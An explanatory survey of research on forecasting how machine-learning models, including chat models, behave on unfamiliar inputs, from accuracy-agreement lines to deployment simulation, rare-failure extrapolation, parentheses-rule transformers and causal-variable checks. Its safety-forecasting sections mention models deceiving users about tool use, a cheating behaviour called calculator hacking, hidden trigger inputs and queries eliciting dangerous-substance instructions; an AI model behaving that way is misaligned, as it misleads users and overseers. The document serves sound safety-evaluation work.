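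Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, on familiar pictures and on new ones. On the probit scale, these agreement rates also lay on a line whenever the accuracies did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. We can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to predict each model's accuracy on new pictures from its accuracy on familiar ones. For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226, so it predicts about 88% for the model with 95% accuracy on familiar pictures. That is 4 points too high, but CIFAR-10.2 was the worst case among the datasets with a clear line. On the others, the average error was about 2 points or less.

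A refined version of the method also uses how often each pair of models agrees on the new inputs. Each pair gives an equation for the average of its two unknown accuracies (on the probit scale), and with three or more models we can solve for every accuracy. The models need not be independent. Using saved copies from different stages of one training run, the method predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a similar rebuilt collection, with an average error of 2.2 points. Baek and colleagues could not explain why the two lines coincide, and found that they do not coincide for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

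The linear relation between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on new ones can disappear entirely. In one task, models detect tumours in tissue samples, and the new samples come from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples scored between about 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% on the new ones. Agreement rates can be used to detect such cases, because they don't lie on a line either. The refined agreement method was off by 5.5 points on average for the tissue samples, compared with 11.9 for thresholded confidence. On wildlife photographs, where the linear fit was also poor, the refined agreement method was off by 5.0 points and plain average confidence by 4.5.

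Across a set of models, higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can cause this when the inputs also contain nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the right answer.

### Choosing between similar models

In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers, networks that process images with attention heads. They found that accuracy on familiar images generally had a low correlation with accuracy on shifted images. Their benchmark, OoD-ViT-NAS, covers 3,000 designs that differ in features such as the number of layers, tested on eight datasets that depart from ImageNet. The correlation was highest on the dataset whose images had changed least. Designs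 with the best familiar accuracy for their size generally fell short of the best available on shifted data.

The researchers also tried to predict shifted accuracy from the designs themselves. They measured success with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had a τ of only 0.36, so the bigger network did better in about 68% of pairs. Parameter count was still a better predictor than seven more elaborate measures designed to judge a network without training it.

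These findings are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues, whose models differed widely in familiar accuracy. Among the vision transformers, on average, familiar accuracy varied by only 1.4 points and shifted accuracy by 3.8, though shifted accuracy varied by as much as 11.85 points on one kind of shift. A line may fit very well across a wide range of models and still be little help in choosing between those with nearly equal familiar accuracy. Each group of 1,000 transformers also took its weights from one large network, rather than being trained separately. Even so, choosing between leading language models with similar benchmark scores is much like choosing between these transformers.

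### Replaying real conversations

There are few independently trained chat models to fit an accuracy line to, but developers can predict how often a new one will misbehave by running it on messages like those it will soon receive. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with GPT-5-series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the rate of each kind in the simulation as their forecast of its rate after release.

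The researchers compared these forecasts with a more traditional test, which uses conversations selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the traditional test. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, even a crude method might correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model.

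A better test compares the simulation with the assumption that misbehaviour rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a better forecast than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better mainly where rates had changed a good deal, in 8 of 11 such cases. Using the previous rate takes no extra computation, and any method based on a model's internals would have to beat it too.

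The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as imperfect copies of the tools the model uses. Changes in what users asked mattered less. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the advice to run a model in the environment where people will use it, but shows that the environment is hard to copy.

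### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that replaying conversations reveals little about very rare behaviour, because a sample of ordinary size may contain no examples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast rare failures by measuring how close each test query comes to causing one.

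Researchers can forecast rare behaviour by first estimating each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply will show the behaviour. They can sample many replies to the query or, if they are looking for one specific text, compute the probability that the model will write it. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand. The researchers then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect these points to lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest score in a much larger sample of queries.

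If the points do lie on a straight line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.14 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would find none with more than a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing a failure. Extending the line to 100,000 queries predicts that the worst one will cause a failure about once in seven tries. Even if each of those 100,000 queries had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

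Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, with queries designed to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the dangerous direction, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

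The forecasts were more accurate in some of the other experiments. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies instead of computing the probability of one specific text, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. But in all of these experiments the small and large samples came from the same source, so the large sample was unfamiliar only in containing rarer queries. Jones and colleagues leave changes in the kind of query to later work.

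A more recent test produced poor forecasts even without such a shift. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, on any prompt, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was nearly two orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 others.

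Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into several parts. One is chance variation in the highest test scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. Another is curvature, since the scores may not rise in a straight line. The most worrying part comes from rare kinds of input that appear in deployment but not in the test, like those that turn on Srivastava's hidden switch. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on the rare kind, no method that uses only common prompts can predict the failure.

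Their remedy is to train the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, by repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. A version designed to alter the model as little as possible cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held out of training. But the training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't protect against a kind of failure missing from those examples.

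Measuring small elicitation probabilities also takes many samples. If a query produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples will contain no such reply about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples. The method samples from an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then corrects for the difference. Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original model is on average 2,000 times less likely to write them. The estimate for the original model is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers create the unsafe version by changing the model's activations as it runs (activation steering), so estimating the model's outputs this way requires access to its internals.

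## Small models trained on data that fits two rules

The output-based methods described so far all use some difference in outputs, such as how confident a model is or how often it agrees with others. The parentheses models of Li and colleagues give almost identical answers on familiar inputs but behave very differently on new ones, because their training data fits both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses) and a stricter nesting rule. The training set contains 200,000 strings of up to 40 parentheses, half of which pass both rules and half of which fail both, and each model goes through it five times. Li and colleagues then test the models on 1,000 new strings that pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

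The 270 models are small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, with 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. The researchers varied three hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training: the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads in each layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero during training. They trained 15 models with different random seeds for each of the 18 combinations.

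### Three rules from one training set

Each model's score is the share of new strings it rejects. A model that applies the nesting rule perfectly rejects all of them, and a model that only counts rejects none. But 18 models rejected about 55%, and they turned out to be following a third rule, which accepts a string if its first symbol is an opening parenthesis. (About 55% of the new strings begin with a closing one.) Two short strings are enough to tell the three rules apart:

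| Rule | ")(" | "())(" | Share of new strings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | accept | accept | 0% |
| Nesting | reject | reject | 100% |
| First symbol | reject | accept | about 55% |

Neither string would be enough alone. Nesting and first-symbol models both reject ")(", while counting and first-symbol models both accept "())(".

These 18 models can't be using the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it would wrongly accept about half of the strings that fail both rules. That would give an accuracy of 75%, and the models score at least 99%. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a circuit that was useful early in training and that the models later learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones. Two observations support this. All 18 models have one layer and were trained without weight decay, which earlier researchers had found to remove unneeded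 circuits, and every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count. Many of the counting models also went through a period in training when they rejected about 55% of new strings. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not locate the circuit. If it is right, a model can contain a rule that has no visible effect on any familiar input but determines its output on unfamiliar ones.

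Some of the models didn't fit any of the three rules neatly. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every new string, but only 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and only 3 rejected them all. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing, which fits the one-layer models better than the three-layer models, whose scores varied widely.

No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, while most two-layer models tended to follow it. Weight decay made nesting more common in two-layer models and counting more common in the others. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data shifted the rejection rate on new strings by more than 90 percentage points. This is an unusually clear case of underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it.

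### Reading the rule from attention

The predictors are attention patterns on familiar strings. At each position in a string, the depth is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. A position with a negative depth is a violation, because some parenthesis has closed before it opened. The string "())())" fails both rules, so it could appear in the training data, and it has three violations:

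| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The model classifies the string at a marker after the last symbol. At that marker, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the marker and the positions before it. A head tracks violations on a string if its weights on the violations are all higher, or all lower, than its weights on the other parentheses. In the example, a head that put 0.2 on each of the three violations and 0.1 on each of the other parentheses would be tracking violations. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other parentheses.

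Some hierarchical heads, called violation-detecting heads, consistently favour violations. Sign-matching heads favour violations when the string ends at a negative depth and the other positions when it doesn't. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

The simplest forecast is that a model will follow the nesting rule on new strings if it has at least one head that is hierarchical on familiar strings. The researchers tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers, counting a model as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the models with such a head, 96% followed the rule. However, only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, perhaps because a transformer can also check nesting with attention spread evenly over the string.

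Li and colleagues first published the study in July 2025, when its main argument relied on correlations across the whole set of models. A revised version adds tests on models that were not used to fit the predictors. It compares the hierarchical-head forecast with a standard machine-learning predictor that uses 15 general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, none specific to nesting, and with a predictor that uses only the hyperparameters. The table gives each predictor's AUC-ROC for identifying nesting models.

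| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out combinations of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random held-out models, the hyperparameters were the best predictor, so anyone who knew how these models were trained could have predicted their behaviour without examining their internals. The 0.85 for hierarchical heads is also somewhat inflated, because a third of the models have one layer, and these never have hierarchical heads and never learn nesting. Part of the score therefore comes from separating one-layer models from deeper ones.

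The test in the last column favours internals, because hyperparameters could hardly distinguish the models in it. Each held-out group consists of 30 models with the same depth and weight decay. They differ only in random seed and number of heads per layer, and the number of heads had no detectable effect on which rule a model learned. Attention did help distinguish these nearly identically trained models, and ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one about three times in four.

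The general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both tests. This supports the claim that activations on familiar inputs contain information about behaviour on new ones. It is weaker support for the claim that understanding the activations helps, because the general statistics were not designed to detect nesting.

### The same approach with English questions

The revised version also includes an experiment on 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. A model could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" They give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't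 sing dance?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The training data contained only sentences for which both rules give the same question, and all 79 models handled such sentences perfectly.

The predictor here is whether a model has an attention head in its first three layers that, just before the model writes the question, gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Of those 59, 76% followed the main-clause rule (precision), and 85% of all the models that followed the rule had such a head (recall). These figures imply that 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so guessing it for every model would be right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for predictions based on the head. A cross-validated test with a slightly different definition of rule-following gave an AUC-ROC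 of 0.76. The head has some predictive value, but it is much less useful than the 96% for parentheses might suggest.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether the hierarchical heads help a model check nesting, Li and colleagues made every head in the model spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. This removes the attention pattern but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected if those heads were part of the check. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads seem to interfere with the nesting rule even though they are just as strongly associated with it.

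Flattening all the heads at once makes it hard to tell which head causes an effect, as the first version of the paper acknowledged. The revised version therefore repeats the test one head at a time, and also tries each head's average pattern in place of even attention. The effects of single heads were smaller but in the same directions. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning to check nesting or a useful part that malfunctions on new strings. They reject the idea that these heads are leftovers like the first-symbol circuit, because the heads are more common in models with weight decay.

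This result is less strange than it sounds, because the ablation results classify heads by what they do on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have seen. When the researchers instead classified heads by what they do on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce the share of new strings the models rejected. The two classifications differ because heads can change their behaviour. About 23% of the heads that are hierarchical on familiar strings are not hierarchical on new ones, and 25% of the sign-matching heads become violation detectors. (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports a related problem, that simplified descriptions of a network generally match it less well on new inputs.) So the heads a forecaster could use mostly seem to have helped with the rule they predicted. A forecaster who had seen only familiar strings could not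 have identified with certainty the heads that worked against it.

Flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed the verdicts on new strings a great deal. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, probably partly because the effects on familiar strings were nearly all close to zero and so varied little. A researcher who ran this ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings and become unreliable on new ones. They conclude that an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

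The question-forming models gave a third result. Ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed the models' preference between the two rules by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. These heads predict the main-clause rule but appear neither to help nor to hinder it. Li and colleagues therefore claim that the sign-matching heads prove a predictor can work against the behaviour it predicts, but not that this is usual.

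### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

An earlier workshop paper from the group, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), challenged the common view among interpretability researchers that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour. The later paper draws on instrumentalism, the position in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting what we will observe. An instrumentalist may treat quarks as convenient variables in a successful theory, whereas a realist thinks they exist. Li and colleagues treat the hierarchical heads as traces of whatever the model has learned and judge them by whether they predict its outputs, without insisting that they have found the mechanism that checks nesting.

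Li and colleagues point out that other sciences rely on correlations too. Geneticists have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers without editing anyone's genes. Editing can also mislead. One popular technique activates a tumour-suppressing gene, so the cells that survive tend to be those in which that gene's response is defective. Li and colleagues ask why it should be any easier to isolate a single mechanism in a neural network.

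In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that methods may work without anyone knowing why, citing probes that detect sentiment and interventions that make a model refuse requests. But they argue that this success isn't guaranteed to last. Probes fail when inputs change, and edits to what a model "knows" can stop working when someone rephrases the question. For safety-critical uses, they argue, people have to ask when a method will stop working. Success on a test justifies trust elsewhere only if the test has ruled out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the test but fail elsewhere.

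Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that a causal model's predictions will usually work as well after someone intervenes on the variables as before, while a non-causal model's predictions may become very wrong. For example, a barometer predicts rain well, but not after someone has moved its needle by hand. Huang and colleagues report that, in language models, the features with a distinctive causal role are the most robust predictors of whether an answer is right.

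Much of the disagreement depends on whether the inputs change or the training methods do. The parentheses study changes the inputs, but its forecast is about models and relies on a link between heads and rules across a population of models. That link can hold on new strings even if the heads behave differently there, but it is much more vulnerable to changes in how people train the models. If a developer penalised hierarchical heads during training, models might check nesting in some other way and the forecast would fail, much as with the barometer. A causal account of how each model checks nesting would be less vulnerable to such changes.

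But causal evidence also has to transfer to new inputs. The ablation on familiar strings was a proper causal experiment, yet its result poorly predicted what the same ablation did on new strings. This fits Joshi and colleagues' view that an intervention supports conclusions only for the conditions in which researchers tried it. Li and colleagues' experiments show that a predictor needn't be a cause, but they don't provide a way to tell in advance when the correlation will fail.

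### Changing which rule models learn

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the parentheses task to study the effects of changing the training data. They start from the behaviour they want on new inputs and try to work out which training data will produce it. Their method relies on the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's weights. If we take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small margin of the solution's, halving that margin shrinks their volume by a factor of about 2^λ. A solution with a lower λ therefore has more nearby settings that are almost as good.

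According to Bayesian theory, if two solutions fit n training examples equally well, the odds favour the one with the lower λ by roughly n to the power of the difference. With 200,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds would be about 450 to 1. Raising the λ of the counting solution should therefore lead more models to learn nesting. (This assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as Bayesian theory does, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is a hypothesis.)

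They took 30 of the models that Li and colleagues had trained and estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change λ. They then looked for strings that affected three strongly nesting models very differently from three counting models, and found two types. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and should raise λ for nesting. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other and spend at least as many positions below zero depth as above it, and should raise λ for counting. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding more of them to the training data doesn't directly favour either rule.

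Wang and Murfet replaced some of the rejected strings in the training set with one type or the other and trained 100 new models on each version.

| Training data | Average share of new strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

All 100 models learned to count when the training data had more "almost nested" strings. With more "almost equal" strings, nesting became more common, as the researchers had hoped, because the added strings lowered λ for both solutions, but more for nesting. The researchers had expected them to raise λ for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

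This kind of prediction is harder than forecasting what a finished model will do, and the direction was right both times. But the experiment compares the new training sets only with the original one, so it doesn't show whether a simpler method, such as choosing the strings on which nesting models are least confident, would have worked as well. Using the method also requires knowing which existing models nest and which count, and this was found by testing them on the new strings. The experiment didn't check whether hierarchical heads still predict the nesting rule in the 200 models trained on altered data, which would have been a good test of the causal objection.

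### Would a few test strings do as well?

This study was designed so that accuracy on familiar inputs would not help predict how a model treats new strings. That makes it a sensible test of whether a model's internals contain information that accuracy lacks, but it provides little evidence about whether examining them is the best way to get that information. Suppose one model rejects 90% of the new strings and another rejects 10%. Testing each model on five of these strings and taking the majority result would identify its leaning correctly 99% of the time. Models with rejection rates near 50% would need more strings, but running a few dozen takes hardly any time on networks this small.

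Joshi and colleagues compare cases like this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The string ")(" can likewise reveal a difference between the parentheses models. A researcher has to think of testing it, but finding the hierarchical heads also requires the idea of a violation, because their definition relies on it. Anyone who has that idea can easily write a string that contains a violation and still has equal counts of opening and closing parentheses. The general attention statistics don't require the idea, but a predictor based on them has to learn from other models whose verdicts on the new strings are already known.

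Even someone who knew nothing about nesting would probably have found the difference quickly. About 16% of random strings of 20 parentheses have as many opening as closing parentheses but aren't properly nested, so anyone who tested several of the models on a few dozen random strings would have seen them disagree. The training data lacked strings of this kind only because Li and colleagues had removed them.

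The first-symbol rule is a behaviour that the task's design did not call for. The researchers found it by plotting the models' outputs on the new strings and noticing a cluster of nearly identical ones. Examining hierarchical heads could not have revealed it, because one-layer models don't have any.

Examining a model's internals would be most useful when the inputs that would reveal a problem are too rare to find by chance and nobody knows what to look for, as with the hidden switch in Srivastava's proofs. Lee and colleagues hope that researchers will be able to study a model on familiar inputs and work out which kinds of input are likely to cause problems. Their example is models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Through trial and error with different inputs, researchers discovered that some of these models were using a shortcut and could often answer correctly after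 seeing only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers could use interpretability to find such flaws without first having to guess the right test.

The parentheses models would be convenient for trying this. Researchers who hadn't been told about the two rules could receive the trained models and the familiar strings, and try to work out from the internals which new strings would make the models disagree. Their success could be compared with that of a second group that saw only the models' outputs and could try any strings it liked.

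## Predicting whether a single answer is correct from causal variables

The attention heads in the parentheses study predicted which rule a model would follow, whether or not they helped the model follow it. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, believe that only the features a language model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Given a new question and the model's reply, they try to predict whether the reply is correct.

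They reason that a model that keeps answering one kind of question correctly probably has a systematic way of doing so, which researchers can find by studying familiar questions that the model gets right. If the model treats a new question in the same way, its answer is probably right too; otherwise, a right answer would be partly luck. This check can raise a false alarm if the model has a second method that works just as well on the new question. It can also miss an error if the model goes through its usual steps but gets one of them wrong.

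### Locating a variable in the activations

The search begins with a high-level causal model, a short description of the intermediate steps in a task. Huang and colleagues took their causal models from earlier research. The one for price questions, from Wu and colleagues' 2023 study of the language model Alpaca, has the two limit checks described earlier as its intermediate variables. Everything else in the question, such as the currency sign, is background.

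To find each variable in the activations, the researchers used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method that Geiger and colleagues developed. A network may spread one variable over many units, each of which also carries other information, so swapping whole units can transfer too much or too little. DAS instead looks for one or more directions in the space of activations and swaps only the part that lies along them:

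r_inv = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

Here r_base is the activation at some layer and position for the question that receives the swap, and r_src is the corresponding activation for the question that supplies the new value. The rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying an activation by QᵀQ keeps the part along those vectors, and multiplying it by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the first question and (1, 5) for the second, and Q were the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the first activation has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 and the second has the value 4.6. The swap moves the first activation 2 units along the direction, to (4.2, 2.6), and leaves its component at right angles to that direction unchanged. Real activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct have 4,096 numbers at each layer and position, but a single direction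 was enough for the price checks.

DAS learns Q from pairs of questions for which the high-level model predicts the result of a swap, such as the $12 and $7 questions in the earlier patching example. It adjusts Q to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the expected answer after the swap. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs drawn from 1,024 questions that the network had answered correctly.

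Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the expected answer. If it is 1, the network reacts to these swaps exactly as the high-level model predicts. Other high-level models may fit too, as Méloux and colleagues showed with XOR networks.

### Counterfactual simulation

The better of the two predictors, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from a new question and checks whether it leads to the same answer in familiar surroundings. The surroundings come from verified questions, which are familiar questions that the model is known to have answered correctly. The score is

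f = (1/k) Σ 1[answer after swap i = expected answer],

where k is the number of verified questions and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether a ₤7 item costs between ₤5 and ₤10. If it reached this answer by its usual route, both the lower and upper checks must have passed. To test the lower check, researchers transplant it from the lira question into verified dollar questions where the model answered no because the item was too cheap. The answer should change to yes. They test the upper check the same way, using questions where the item was too expensive. The table shows invented results for ten verified questions. In the second lira question, the item costs ₤12 and the model wrongly answers yes.

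| Verified questions (answer: no) | Part transplanted | Item at ₤7: swaps that gave yes | Item at ₤12: swaps that gave yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the item too cheap | lower check | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Five with the item too expensive | upper check | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Score | | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The right answer gets the higher score. For the ₤12 item, the activations apparently contained a failed upper check, but the model still answered yes. When the model answers no, exactly one check should have failed, since no price is both below the lower limit and above the upper one. Researchers then take verified questions whose answer is yes and look for the one check that changes the answer to no.

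Averaging over many verified questions is necessary because the variable doesn't determine the answer alone. Let V be the variable, Y the answer and B everything else in the activation. B also has some influence, so a single swap might give the expected answer by luck. The average over many different backgrounds estimates the effect of V itself:

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

For tasks where a clear answer is hard to extract from the reply, Huang and colleagues use a second version of the score. It averages the log probability that the network assigns after each swap to the first n tokens of the expected reply.

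The expected answer in the lira example comes from the model's own reply, so the score measures whether the variable and the reply agree. It can catch errors where the variable is right but something later in the network overrides it, as with the ₤12 item, and errors where the variable is so garbled that it gives different answers against different backgrounds. But if the model misreads ₤12 as a price below the limit, the upper check will be a clear pass, all ten swaps will give yes, and the wrong answer will get a perfect score. Confidence scores fail on consistent mistakes like this, and counterfactual simulation can too.

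### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation has to run the model once for every verified question. Value probing avoids this cost by training a small linear classifier to read the variable's value from the part of the activation where DAS located it. The score is the probability of the most likely value,

f = max_i τ(x)_i,

where τ(x)_i is the probability that the classifier gives to value i. If it gives the upper check a 97% probability of having passed, the score is 0.97. If it gives 3%, the score is also 0.97, because the classifier is equally sure that the check failed. A probability of 55% gives a score of only 0.55, which suggests that the network has not settled the matter.

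Huang and colleagues expected low scores for activations that fall between the clusters for different values and for activations outside the region where all the clusters lie. But a linear classifier with two values can easily miss the second kind. Its confidence grows with distance from the dividing line, so an activation far beyond either cluster may score close to 1 even though it is unlike anything in the training data. Value probing also doesn't use the model's reply, so it can't detect a reply that contradicts the variable.

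### Five tasks and ten alterations

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two altered versions. Accuracy on familiar questions follows each task's name, and accuracy on each altered version follows its description.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable checked (directions used) | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges (96%) | Say whether a price lies between two limits | The two limit checks (1) | Lira signs (91%); typing errors (80%) |
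| Names (98%) | Complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other | Whether the answer is the first or second name (256) | Chinese poets' names in Chinese characters (83%); reworded question (71%) |
| Cities (90%) | Fill in the country of a city | The country (1,024) | Labels in another language (86%); examples only from Suriname (78%) |
| Multiple choice (65%) | Answer exam questions from the MMLU benchmark | Position of the chosen option (4) | Options labelled Alfa to Delta (60%); a misleading fifth option (55%) |
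| Harry Potter (97%) | Pretend not to know the books when shown a passage from them | Whether to refuse (4) | Longer passages (96%); reworded question (92%) |

The misleading fifth option reads "The correct answer is A", and the researchers removed questions whose correct answer was A. In the Harry Potter task, an answer counts as correct if it reveals nothing about Harry Potter, so the predictor forecasts whether the model will follow an instruction.

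DAS isolates some variables much more precisely than others. The country variable takes up 1,024 directions, a quarter of the activation, so swapping it may also carry over much other information about the city. This doesn't necessarily make the prediction less accurate, but it makes the claim to have isolated a single causal variable weaker than it is for the price checks.

For each task, the researchers drew three random datasets, each with 2,048 questions for training, 1,024 for choosing settings and 1,024 for testing (half as many for Harry Potter). Half the answers in every set were right. They compared counterfactual simulation and value probing with confidence scores and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained some of these probes on activations at the last position of the prompt, a common choice in earlier work, some on background features that play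 no part in the high-level model, and some on the causal variables themselves.

Training a probe for price questions takes 1,024 wrong answers, and a model that errs 4% of the time has to answer about 25,600 questions to produce that many. DAS and counterfactual simulation learn only from right answers, which Huang and colleagues count as an advantage. However, they chose the layers and the number of directions by how well the resulting scores separated right from wrong answers on the validation set, so their method also needed some wrong answers.

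### Results on the altered questions

The table gives AUC-ROC for six of the predictors. Confidence scores use temperature 1 (no scaling), and the last row averages the ten rows above it.

| Alteration | Confidence, first tokens | Confidence, answer tokens | Probe, last position | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira signs | 0.631 | 0.544 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
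| Prices: typing errors | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names: Chinese | 0.767 | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names: reworded | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.444 | 0.665 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Cities: other language | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: Suriname | 0.693 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: new labels | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
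| Multiple choice: extra option | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer | 0.626 | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 0.739 | 0.491 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
| Average | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

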